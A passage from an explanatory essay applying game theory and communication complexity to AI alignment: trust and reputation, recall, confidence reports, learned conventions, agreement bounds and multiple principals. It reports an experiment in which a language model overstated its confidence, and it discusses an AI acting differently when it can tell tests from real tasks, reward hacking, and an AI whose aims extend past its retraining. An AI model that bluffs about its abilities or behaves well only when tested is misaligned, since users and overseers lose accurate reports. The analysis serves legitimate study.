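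The pattern of alternate carelessness also fails when each user plays only once, because no user will accept −1 today to benefit the next one. The assistant then can't average more than 2. A user delegates only if there is some chance of diligence, so diligence must be among the assistant's best choices in that round, and diligence gives it 2. This limit no longer holds if users can see the probabilities with which the assistant chooses, as well as its past actions. The assistant could then be diligent a third of the time, just enough for users to break even by delegating, and average nearly 8/3. In this game, more openness about the assistant's policy would raise its own payoff and leave users with almost nothing.

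If everyone knows which task is the last, the threat fails. The assistant will be careless on the last task, so nobody will delegate it. The assistant then has nothing to lose by being careless on the task before, and so on back to the first. Delegation can survive if users think there is a small chance that the assistant is a type that is always diligent. Suppose each user cares only about her own task. On the last task, she delegates if the probability of that type is at least 1/3. With two tasks left, 1/9 is enough, because an ordinary assistant will sometimes imitate the diligent type to win the last task. Each further task divides the required probability by three, so with five left, 1/243 is enough.

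Fudenberg and Maskin show that this result does not make outcomes predictable, because it depends on which odd type people suspect. By varying the type, a theorist can recover every outcome that the infinitely repeated game allows, however small the type's probability.

### When she sees only results

Suppose the person can no longer see whether the assistant was careless, only whether the task failed. Tasks fail 10% of the time after diligent work and 60% after careless work. If she stops delegating after the first failure, diligence is now worthwhile for the assistant only if δ is at least 0.53. Even if the assistant is always diligent, she stops after ten tasks on average, and at δ = 0.8 its expected total payoff falls from 10 to about 7.1.

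She can do better by forgiving some failures. At δ = 0.8 she can overlook 72% of them at random and still give the assistant just enough reason to be diligent. The total then rises to 9.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves that very patient players can avoid nearly all of this loss. The main condition is that results give statistical evidence of which of two players has deviated. For example, the person could let the assistant do an occasional task carelessly and stop allowing this after a failure, which punishes the assistant without making her worse off. But this requires a lasting relationship, and it brings back the full range of equilibria.

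### What the future means for an AI system

A shop that cheats its customers will still be around to face the consequences. Whether the same is true of an AI system depends on how its developers run it and on what it values, if it values anything.

Suppose there is an 80% chance of another task and a 60% chance that the developer retrains the assistant before that task. If the assistant gives no weight to what its retrained successor receives, its effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, just too low for diligence. If its aims extend to its successors, retraining does not shorten its future, and the factor stays at 0.8. An observer cannot tell from the deployment schedule which case applies.

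Suppose n copies of an AI system share a reputation and care about their joint payoff, and that one careless act ends delegation to all of them. A single copy gains 1 by being careless but reduces the group's payoff by 2n in every later round. Diligence can then be sustained if δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2n), which is about 0.005 for a hundred copies. But if all hundred are careless at the same moment, the gain also grows a hundredfold, and the threshold is 1/3, the same as for a single copy. If users don't pool their records, or if each copy cares only about its own conversation, the shared reputation has no effect.

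Memory matters as well, and less of it can be better. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes an AI agent on a free trial. If it remembers that the trial is over, it behaves well during the trial and cheats afterwards, so the customer foresees this and walks away. If it can't tell, it has reason to behave well throughout. The trust game shows the same thing with two tasks, where carelessness on the first loses the second. An assistant that doesn't know which task it is on must use the same probability of carelessness, q, for both, and its expected total is

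3q + (1 − q)(2 + 3q + 2(1 − q)) = 4 − q²

This is highest at q = 0. An assistant that remembers would be careless on the second task, and the arrangement unravels.

Safety testing relies on something similar. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) lists tests in simulated environments among the reasons for modelling AI agents as forgetful. An assistant has to treat a test and a real task alike unless it can tell them apart, in which case it can act differently in each, like the agent that remembers its trial. Forgetting is also hard to prove. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that software could keep hidden copies of supposedly deleted information unless secure hardware prevents this.

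People can also make promises to an AI system. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* observes that people control so much of what an AI system sees that it has little basis for believing them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon over long-term commitments.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the most ambitious use of repeated interaction. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they model people and AI systems under current law as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that the two sides can trade repeatedly in small amounts and have something to lose by fighting. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It,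 questions whether such bargains would last. It argues that people often keep promises even when nobody can punish them, because evolution gave them a sense of honour that goes beyond self-interest, and that AI systems need not have one.

The threshold formula shows where the two sides disagree. Small trades keep g, the gain from betrayal, low, and the argument from repetition holds as long as only small betrayals are possible. For a system that could take everything at once, g would be huge, and there would be no later round in which anyone could punish it.

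### When reputation disciplines stated confidence

An assistant often has to say how likely it is to succeed before a user decides whether to rely on it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an assistant that earns a fee whenever the user relies on it, whether or not it succeeds. The user must delegate the task, rather than do it herself, to learn whether the assistant would succeed.

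In a simple numerical version, a finished task is worth 10 to her. Doing it herself always succeeds but takes effort worth 5 to her, while delegating carries a fee of 1. Half of the tasks are easy for the assistant and half are hard, and it succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. She gains by delegating only if the chance of success is above 60%, so she would like to delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones. The assistant knows which kind it faces and reports either high or low confidence. It may be honest, or it may be strategic and choose whichever report earns it more.

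On the last task, a strategic assistant always reports high confidence because its reputation no longer matters. Knowing this, the user delegates after a high report if she thinks there is at least a 1/4 chance that the assistant is honest. Otherwise, she ignores the report.

The game has two tasks, and the second represents all future interactions. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium on either task. If the user believed that every high report was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck. The assistant would then face no penalty for false claims, so it would start making them.

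How much a strategic assistant exaggerates on the earlier task depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. The figures below assume that the person already knows how able the assistant is and delegates only after high reports.

- If she starts with at least a 0.75 probability that it is honest, her trust survives a failure. The assistant claims high confidence on every hard task, however patient it is.
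- Between about 0.29 and 0.75, one failure can cost it her trust. Bluffing on a hard task earns a fee now and fails with probability 0.8. The assistant holds back only if its future business is worth more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 fees.
- Between 0.25 and 0.29, if strategic assistants always bluffed, a high report would lose her trust even when the task went well. Here the assistant holds back if its future business is worth more than one fee.

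Reputation therefore limits exaggerated confidence only when it is fragile and the future is valuable, and even then only partly. A patient assistant in the middle range bluffs on about 4% of hard tasks if the person initially thinks it is honest with probability 0.3, on 25% if that probability is 0.5, and on 75% if it is 0.7. At these rates, one failure leaves the person exactly undecided about whether to trust the assistant again. If the assistant is even more patient, it bluffs just as often, and the person only forgives failures more often. Each strategic assistant exaggerates more when people initially trust it more, although if that trust is justified, fewer assistants are strategic.

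In the full model, the user learns about both ability and honesty, and a reputation for ability likewise encourages bluffing. An assistant may also understate its confidence so that the user does an easy task herself and sees no evidence about the assistant. This works only if a low report makes her think at least as well of the assistant as a high one would, which is difficult because honest assistants report high confidence on every easy task. In equilibrium, understating works only if she believes honest assistants are a minority.

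These results are bleaker than those of the trust game, partly because of how Arghal and colleagues choose among equilibria. They rule out any last-round play that is worse for both players than another equilibrium, so the user can't threaten to stop delegating purely as a punishment. In the trust game, the person who saw only results made that threat, and stopped after failures she knew might be innocent. The user in Arghal and colleagues' model also never delegates just to learn something. The researchers note that a user who did would be less exposed to an assistant that avoids being tested.

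In an experiment, a language model played the assistant and was told its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. Where always bluffing is optimal in theory, it bluffed 72% of the time. Its stated expectations explain the difference, because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate and how secure its reputation was. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, playing the game widened the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from about 0.10 to 0.19.

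These tests used a formula in place of a human user. Arghal and colleagues calculate that someone who believed the model's reports would lose 68% of the benefit an honest assistant would have given her. Knowing exactly how the model exaggerates would recover less than a third of that loss, because she still couldn't tell easy tasks from hard ones when both produce the same report.

### Learning a convention over many rounds

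Repetition can also help players who want the same thing. In the draft game, a pair can stay at 0.5 forever because they have no convention. The optimal plans for assistance games come from a coordinator, which real users don't have. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask how well two players can do if they start without a convention and learn from results.

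In each of T rounds, the person sees what she currently wants and takes an action, such as typing a word. The assistant sees the action but not what she wants, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Her wants may change in any way between rounds, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The assistant sees the reward after each round, unlike the one in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game. In practice, this would mean knowing how satisfied she was every time.

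Regret compares what the players collect with what the best fixed strategy would have earned. Assistance regret applies this to the pair:

R = α × (total for the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total actually collected)

If R grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The factor α is the share of the best total that the pair aims for.

Aiming for all of it would take too much computation. With ten wants, five words and eight possible edits, there are 320 billion pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues get around this by treating the assistant's policy as a menu with one entry for each word, giving the edit that word will produce. The person picks the entry that best suits what she wants. A new entry helps only if it beats everything already on the menu, so it adds less to a long menu than to a short one. Mathematicians call functions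 with such diminishing returns submodular, and efficient methods can get close to their maximum.

A small example shows why these methods fall short of the best menu. Suppose there are six equally common wants and only two words, so the menu has two entries. One edit satisfies wants 1, 2, 4 and 5, another satisfies 1, 2 and 3, and a third satisfies 4, 5 and 6. Choosing the most useful edit first and then the best addition to it satisfies five wants. The best menu contains the second and third edits, which together satisfy all six.

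With many words and wants, the gap can be larger. Efficient methods can guarantee a share of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that doing better on this kind of covering problem is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend the result to assistance games. Unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than T for any α above 1 − 1/e. This is a worst-case result, and many actual games may be easier.

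The algorithms reach the 63% target without a coordinator. The person's algorithm computes a good pair of policies from what she wanted in earlier rounds, plays her half of it, and rarely changes plan. The assistant's algorithm learns separately for each word which response has scored well recently, so it can adapt when she changes plan. Regret over T rounds then grows in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds.

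If the person and the assistant agree on a code in advance, the person can announce each change of plan with a string of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to discover the new plan by trial and error. The rate improves to T^(1/2), so halving the average takes only four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The bounds also grow with the number of actions. For five words and eight edits, with every unstated constant set to 1, the T^(3/4) bound gives no guarantee until about ten trillion rounds. With the shared code, that number falls to about 500 million. Learning would probably be much faster in practice, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose. The assumption about the person is harder to justify, because she has to run a specialised optimisation algorithm and act on its output,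 whereas the assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning methods.

The guarantee also disappears if her wants can react to what has happened. Suppose she has ten possible wants and nine words, and each new want is the one the pair currently handles worst. Each word can produce only one edit more than half the time, so the want handled worst succeeds at most half the time. The best fixed pair in hindsight would have served the nine most frequent wants, which account for at least 90% of rounds. Even 63% of that is 0.57 per round, compared with at most 0.5 for the actual pair, so regret grows in proportion to T.

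Someone who tires of a style as soon as the assistant has learned it behaves much like an adversary, even though people don't choose their preferences to frustrate software. This model also leaves out the problem of an assistant that changes people's preferences.

### Steering an algorithm that maximises engagement

Many systems learn from how long people use them, which can be a poor guide to what people value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user with two selves. A reflective self decides whether to accept what the algorithm offers, and an impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm maximises the total time the user stays. It could be a music service whose data show that distracting songs hold people longer than calm ones, or a chatbot that charges per call and serves an engineer who wants a quick answer.

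This is a Stackelberg game in which the users lead. They first settle on how often to accept each kind of item. The algorithm has enough data to determine these habits, and it chooses its best response to them. Within a session, it updates its estimate of the user's type after each acceptance or refusal.

Suppose that a tempting item holds a user's attention for 10 minutes and a valued item, which she always accepts, holds it for 4. If she accepts the tempting item with probability f, it yields 10f minutes on average. The algorithm will offer the valued item only if 10f is less than 4, so she must accept the tempting item less than 40% of the time. If she accepted it half the time, she would lose some enjoyment and the algorithm would still offer it, because it would yield 5 minutes on average.

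Even that may not be enough if the algorithm hasn't yet identified her type. Suppose three users in ten are like her, while the other seven prefer the tempting item and accept everything. Even if her type always refuses the tempting item, offering it first yields 7 minutes on average, compared with 4 for the valued item. So the algorithm offers the tempting item first whatever her type does. Her refusal then reveals her type, because the others never refuse, and the algorithm switches to valued items.

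She has to decide whether that refusal is worth it. Let the tempting item be worth 4 to her and the valued one 5, and let γ be her own discount factor. Accepting everything gives her 4/(1 − γ). Refusing once gives her nothing now and 5γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, which is more if γ is above 4/5. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that she takes into account. With r for the reward of each item, it must exceed

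r(valued) / (r(valued) − r(tempting))

The critical horizon here is 5 steps. Someone who looks less far ahead accepts the tempting item every time, and in Shirali's words the algorithm "aligns her to its own objective". The critical horizon becomes very long when the two items are almost equally rewarding. With rewards of 4.9 and 5, it is 50 steps, though she then loses only 0.1 each time she accepts the tempting item.

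A small costly signal makes steering easier. Suppose she can press a button that has no effect and takes 0.1 in effort to press. Users who like the tempting item have no reason to press the button, so pressing it reveals her type without her having to refuse everything. She can press it and still accept the tempting item just under 40% of the time while it is on offer, which is worth nearly 1.6. Her first step now yields about 1.5 instead of 0, and the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The effort must be less than the 1.6 that pressing the button saves, or she would do better to refuse outright.

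Shirali's model assumes an unusually well-informed user, who knows what each item is worth to her, and an algorithm with full information about how every type of user behaves. It also treats all users with the same preferences as one player. If a single person starts refusing tempting items while others like her keep accepting them, her refusal gives the algorithm no evidence of what she values. The critical horizon therefore understates the difficulty for one person, because her refusal would be informative only if others like her changed their habits too.

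## Theory: how much communication agreement takes

The players in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model learned a convention from rewards alone, which can take an enormous number of rounds. Players who tell each other what they think might need far fewer. Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how many messages or bits players with different information must exchange to complete a task. Several researchers have used it to study how much players must communicate to reach alignment, even if they reason perfectly and never lie.

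### Agreement with a common prior

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Exchanging messages can make the probabilities common knowledge, though the theorem doesn't cover that process.

Suppose a writing assistant has read a passage that the person hasn't. The assistant knows whether the passage is technical or plain, and the person knows whether her readers are experts or laypeople. All four combinations are equally likely. The passage will confuse her readers only if it is technical and they are laypeople, and in this case both are true.

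- Before either speaks, she puts the chance of confusion at 0.5, because the passage could be technical or plain. The assistant also puts it at 0.5, because her readers could be of either kind.
- She sends her estimate, 0.5. If her readers were experts she would have sent 0, so the assistant now knows that they are laypeople, and its estimate rises to 1.
- The assistant sends 1. If the passage were plain it would have sent 0, so she now knows that it is technical, and her estimate rises to 1 as well.

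Economists describe a player's knowledge as a partition of the possible states into cells. The player knows which cell contains the true state but can't distinguish the states within that cell. Each message above split one cell in two. The players' estimates were equal at the start, but neither player knew that, and the estimates differed by 0.5 after the first message. Players can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply.

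*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two players with a common prior need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to approximately agree on the value of a quantity between 0 and 1. Approximate agreement here means that their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at most δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the bound is 1,000 messages, ignoring constants.

Suppose one player hears the other's estimate m and forms a new estimate g. Both use the same prior, so g must equal m on average, given m. This means the average of g² exceeds the average of m² by the average of (g − m)². As long as the players differ by more than ε with a probability above δ, every message raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². That average can never exceed 1, so the disagreement has to end within 1/(δε²) messages. In the example, her message raises the average from 0.125 to 0.25.

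The bound doesn't depend on how much private information the players have. By contrast, players who each hold n bits must exchange on the order of n bits to approximate a random function of all those bits to within 0.1. Agreement takes less communication because the players only have to match each other, and their shared answer may be wrong or uninformative.

In an extreme case, they ask instead whether the same passage is pitched at the right level, meaning technical for experts or plain for laypeople. Her estimate is 0.5 whatever she knows about her readers, and the assistant's is 0.5 whatever it knows about the passage. Exchanging these estimates rules nothing out, so they agree at 0.5 permanently, although they could work out the answer by combining what they know.

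### Many objectives and no common prior

Assistance games also assume a common prior. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, drops that assumption in a framework that first appeared in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025). The later version, retitled *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), keeps the general bounds and adds stronger lower bounds for particular ways of communicating.

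The framework has N players, some of them people and some AI systems, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of the D states of its task, and each player has its own prior over those states. The players succeed if, on every objective, any two players' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. The prior distance ν measures how far apart two priors are. If a person gives two states probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an assistant gives each 0.5, then ν is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

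Nayebi's procedure has two stages. The players first exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior. They then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's setting. A partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times, there are N partitions, and each split may take on the order of N messages, so the first stage needs up to about N²D messages per objective. With the second stage included, the total for all objectives is on the order of

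MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The bound is the same if players send only "high", "medium" or "low" in place of exact numbers.

D, the number of states, doubles with each yes-or-no feature added to the task, so thirty features give 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. With two players and one objective, the first term is then about 4.3 billion messages, which would take 136 years to send at one per second.

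The first stage may not always work. Suppose neither player has any private information. The person puts the chance of confusion at 0.8, the assistant puts it at 0.5, and each knows the other's prior. Neither is surprised by the other's estimate, so no partition splits, and if both players are Bayesian they will disagree forever. The published proof assumes that players who disagree will eventually surprise each other, but Aumann's theorem supports this only when they share a prior. The upper bound seems to need a further assumption, such as that the players are willing to compromise on a prior.

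Nayebi's lower bounds apply to the hardest cases. For some objectives, states and priors, no protocol of a given kind can use fewer bits than the bound. The values in the last column are for two players, two objectives, thirty features, ε = δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, with unstated constants set to 1.

| Kind of protocol | Order of bits needed | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Any | MN² log(1/ε) | 27 |
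| Final beliefs are no further apart than the priors were | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) | 31 |
| Players first build a common prior, and no single bit shifts the odds by more than a fixed factor | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) | 4.3 billion |

The result in the first row holds even for players with unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes from it that encoding all human values is intractable, but that follows only if the number of values is enormous. For two players, a thousand values and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, roughly a page of text. Nayebi's example of an intractable case has a separate objective for every state, so thirty features produce a billion objectives. The theorem does not establish whether people have that many values.

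The figure in the third row depends on how the players are allowed to communicate. Each player privately knows one cell out of at most D, and with thirty features, a player can name that cell in thirty bits. Two players could tell each other everything they know about a task in sixty bits. They would then agree exactly if they shared a prior, and if they didn't, further talk between Bayesians wouldn't help. The third row excludes such direct statements. It even excludes the messages about the confusing passage, because her 0.5 ruled out expert readers completely.

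Nayebi considers gradual updating more realistic, and shows that the three-word scheme can satisfy the condition with slightly more communication. This view is plausible, because raters who train AI systems mostly send preferences, scores and safety flags, and few people could list everything they know that bears on a judgement. But users can also state facts and explain their reasons, and these bounds don't account for that.

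### Limited computing power and rare events

Real players can't do all this arithmetic, so Nayebi also studies players who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples from them. The time bound for such players grows exponentially with D. Even for two players with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances of one half, the bound is a number of steps written as a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros. This is an upper bound on one method's running time, so a faster method may exist.

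A separate lower bound applies to sampling methods of this type. If two priors differ by ν, finding the difference can take on the order of 1/ν samples. Finding a disagreement about something that happens once in a million cases may therefore take about a million samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers didn't want, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces.

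The inference needs another step. If two priors differ by ν, the expected value of an objective between 0 and 1 differs by at most ν/2. So players whose priors differ by one in a million already agree to within any ordinary ε before they see any private evidence. Rare states matter when a disaster barely changes the average, or when an assistant that searches for high scores seeks those states out. Nayebi says the framework can represent rare events, and an objective could do this by giving them more weight, but the framework contains no assistant that searches. Either way, the practical advice to focus oversight of AI systems on safety-critical situations, rather than spread it evenly, is sensible.

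### From agreement to alignment

All of Nayebi's players evaluate the same objective and differ only in what they believe about the state. So an assistant can pass the test by predicting exactly how much the person would like an edit, even if it then makes a different one because it was trained to. The biased adviser in the rewriting game likewise knew how much of the draft needed work but wanted something else. The framework also leaves out conflicts among people, who may agree on what a policy will do and still want different things.

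So agreement is not enough for alignment, and it may not be necessary either. If it isn't necessary, the lower bounds on the communication needed for agreement don't apply to alignment. If the person values an edit at 0.9, the assistant values it at 0.6, and both value the present text at 0.5, both will choose the edit even though they disagree by 0.3 about its value. An assistant that asks before acting, as in the off-switch game, can serve the person without first agreeing with her about anything.

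Nayebi answers part of this by making the objective whether a given action is best, so that the players discuss what to do. Even then, the test compares their probabilities, although they need only choose the same action to cooperate. The players are idealised on purpose, because the model is meant to be a best case. If honest players with unlimited computing power need a long conversation to agree, then noise, strategic behaviour and limited reasoning can only make agreement harder. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi stated the working principle that whatever is inefficient in the ideal setting is best avoided in practice.

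That reply covers the players but not the tasks. Real players do worse than ideal ones, but real tasks may be far easier than the worst one, so a worst-case figure can be too low or too high. If an objective depends on only three of the thirty features, only eight kinds of state matter instead of a billion. If the person thinks the features are independent, thirty probabilities describe her entire prior. Nayebi accepts this and calls alignment tractable in principle for designers who keep the list of objectives short and exploit the structure of the task. The bounds are best read as a warning against designs in which people try to convey everything they value through scattered judgements of individual cases.

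### Shorter conversations from weaker demands

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), by Natalie Collina and colleagues, makes weaker assumptions about the players, neither of whom needs a prior. The players discuss a new case each day, taking turns to give a prediction, and then learn the outcome. The main requirement is a form of calibration in which a player's predictions must match outcomes on average, even across only the days when the other player had just given a particular prediction.

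Suppose that on one day in ten the assistant says 0.8 and the person replies 0.5. If she is calibrated, half of those cases turn out well, and her average squared error on those days is lower than the assistant's by 0.3², or 0.09. Averaged over all days, the improvement is 0.009. Squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so a conversation can contain at most about 111 rounds with that much disagreement. In general the limit doesn't depend on D and is again on the order of 1/(δε²), where δ is now the share of days on which the players still disagree.

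Calibration is easier to achieve than perfect Bayesian reasoning, and software can enforce it on the assistant's side, but people are often overconfident. The guarantee also holds on average over many days, so the players may still disagree about a particular case. Both players also have to learn the outcomes. A doctor and a diagnostic system often find out who was right, but nobody finds out whether a person would have been happier in the career that an assistant advised against. Nayebi adds that the protocol handles one objective at a time and doesn't allow for noisy messages.

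*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that agreement also brings accuracy under a condition called rectangle substitutes. An accurate estimate here is one close to what the players would reach by pooling all their information. Roughly, the condition is that each player's information becomes less valuable as more of the other's is revealed. Two thermometers in the same room usually meet it, but the question about the level of the passage does not, because each fact is worthless without the other. When the condition holds, Aaronson's procedure gives estimates accurate to within ε after on the order of 1/ε³ bits, and a better procedure needs only on the order of log(1/ε). Players who come close to agreement also stay fairly close.

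Rectangle substitutes is a strong condition. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers players who tell each other which action they currently think best. It proves that the condition, like some related assumptions about learning, holds only in problems that a constant number of bits could solve anyway. Without such assumptions, reaching agreement can take arbitrarily many bits, even when a short conversation of another kind would solve the problem. The share of the best possible payoff that players secure by agreeing can also fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

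### Competition among assistants

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), also by Collina and colleagues, models a user who has no well-aligned assistant, only several that are misaligned in different ways. Competition among them can serve her about as well as a perfectly aligned assistant would. The main condition is that her utility function lies close to the convex hull of theirs, which means that some weighted average of their utilities is nearly the same as hers.

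The rewriting game shows how. Suppose one assistant wants her to rewrite 0.1 more than the draft needs, and another wants 0.1 less. With y for the share she rewrites and x for the share that needs it, the average of their losses is

½(y − x − 0.1)² + ½(y − x + 0.1)² = (y − x)² + 0.01

which is her own loss plus a constant. Now let each assistant's maker commit to a rule for choosing y, and let her pick the assistant whose rule is better for her. If the first always chooses x + 0.1, she loses 0.01 and the second assistant loses 0.04. The second can offer x − 0.09, win her over and cut its own loss to 0.0001. The first then has reason to offer something slightly closer to x, and so on until both offer exactly x.

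The argument works for any number of assistants. If she gets less than she could, the weighted average of the assistants' payoffs is also lower than it could be. At least one assistant would then gain by offering the rule that serves her best, and she would switch to it. This simple version assumes that every assistant can offer that rule, that she can recognize it, and that the assistants don't collude. Each assistant's payoff must also depend on what happens to her when she chooses a rival. A company that only wants her subscription doesn't meet this last condition, although it has its own reasons to offer what she prefers.

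Collina and colleagues tested the condition with language models. They produced many utility functions by varying the wording of a single prompt and having a model evaluate items from MovieLens (film ratings) and ETHICS (moral judgements). Weighted averages of these functions soon came close to a target function, even though no single function did. In simulations where the assistants kept adjusting to one another, competition reliably helped the user when the condition held.

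Varied prompts may produce more varied errors than competing companies do. If the two assistants aimed for 0.1 and 0.3 more rewriting than the draft needs, every weighted average of their aims would be at least 0.1 too high, and competition would give neither assistant a reason to go below that. Developers who all train on human approval could push their assistants towards the same kind of flattery, and adding another such assistant would not bring the hull any closer to the user's aims.

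## Theory: several people with conflicting preferences

An assistance game has only one person, so the assistant never has to decide whose preferences count. Most real assistants serve many people, but they can treat them separately if each person works on her own draft. Conflict arises when several people have to share one result, such as a document or a model that a developer trains on the judgements of thousands of raters.

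### When exaggeration pays

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to any number of people, each with a private reward function. The assistant maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the reward of the worst-off person, while each person maximises only her own. The players therefore no longer share a payoff, and someone who knows how the assistant combines rewards may gain by misleading it.

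Suppose Ana and Ben share a report, and the assistant can produce a short or a long version. Ana prefers the short version by 2 points, and Ben prefers the long version by 3. Each person reports the strength of their preference on a scale from 0 to 10, and the assistant picks the version with the larger reported total. The table shows each person's gain over the version they like less.

| Ana reports | Ben reports | Version | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
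|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | long | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | short | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | coin toss | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If Ben is honest, Ana gains by reporting 10. Ben then does best to report 10 as well. Neither can do better by changing only their own report, so this is an equilibrium, and the assistant can no longer tell from the reports who cares more.

Payments can restore honest reporting. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed for auctions, anyone whose report changes the outcome pays an amount equal to the value that everyone else loses from the change. Ana would have to pay 3 to get something worth 2 to her, so she reports truthfully. Ben pays 2 for something worth 3 to him. But this requires people to pay for influence over software, and it treats money as equally valuable to everyone.

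The same problem arises when people show what they want. Suppose the assistant copies the average sentence length of two sample edits. Ana wants 10 words and Ben wants 20, so honest samples produce 15. If Ben writes 30-word sentences instead, he gets the 20 he wants. Fickinger and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which two people each showed a route through a grid and the assistant inferred a single reward from both routes. The second person did best by showing the route she really liked when her preferences overlapped with the other person's. When the other person valued only something she didn't care about, she did better by showing a misleading route.

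### Why voting rules do not remove the problem

With only two options, the assistant could ignore how strongly people feel and count votes, and nobody would gain by voting for the version they like less. With three options, a person can gain by voting for something other than their favorite. Suppose two people want bullet points, two want a table, and a fifth wants plain prose but prefers a table to bullet points. If she votes honestly, the assistant has to break a tie between bullet points and the table. If she votes for the table instead, it wins.

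Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voting rule must either let people sometimes gain by misstating their rankings or be a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets her favourite outcome. This holds for any rule that picks one of at least three possible outcomes without using chance and lets people rank the outcomes in any order. Fickinger and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to learning from demonstrations when people care little about the demonstrations themselves and much more about what the assistant does afterwards.

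Randomness helps a little, because nobody has a reason to lie if the assistant picks one person at random and does what she wants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof rule, meaning one under which honesty is always a best response. The analysis assumes that preferences are linear and does not address how to estimate them.

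However, random dictatorship can miss compromises that are worth more in total. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a favourite layout that is worth 10 to them and nothing to the other, and a third layout is worth 9 to each. Random dictatorship gives a total of 10, while the compromise gives 18. With the same values and a hundred people who each have a different favourite, the totals are 10 and 900.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of loss is unavoidable in the worst case. With k raters, any strategyproof method of learning from their comparisons can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total, however much data it has.

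### Demonstrations that cost something

In voting, a false report costs nothing. Fickinger and colleagues study a case in which it does, because people get real rewards while they demonstrate. Each person makes T choices herself and lives with the results, and then the assistant makes one choice for everybody. Let R be the value of her best option and Δ the gap between her best option and the next best. They prove that choosing her true favourite less than a share γ of the time is worse for her than being honest whenever

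T > R / ((1 − γ)Δ)

Suppose her best option is worth 0.5, the next is worth 0.4, and γ = 1/2. The threshold is then 10 choices. If she makes more than 10 choices and pretends in at least half of them, she loses more than 0.5, the most she could gain by changing what the assistant does. If the assistant goes by the option each person chose most often, pretending less than half the time doesn't change what it does. So honesty is everyone's best strategy, the rule is not a dictatorship, and it can have any number of options. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply because people now lose value by giving false demonstrations.

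The protection weakens as the assistant takes more actions after the demonstrations. If it takes a thousand, she has a thousand times as much to gain, and by the same reasoning she would have to make more than ten thousand choices herself. When each person gives only one demonstration, the loss from demonstrating falsely is only a modest deterrent. For three people choosing among three options by plurality vote, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that in one ninth of possible preference profiles a person can benefit from a false announcement but not from a false demonstration.

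Honest demonstrations can also leave out what the assistant most needs to know. In the layout example, Ana always picks her own favourite and Ben always picks his, so the assistant never sees that both like the compromise. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the assistant carry out a person's choice only if she hasn't made it before, so that she has to move on to her second favourite, then her third. If the assistant also occasionally acts at random, people have reason to reveal their true rankings. The best possible total can still exceed what this method achieves by a factor on the order of √(M log M) for M options, which is roughly 5 for ten options if the unstated constant is 1.

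### Raters who want to influence the model

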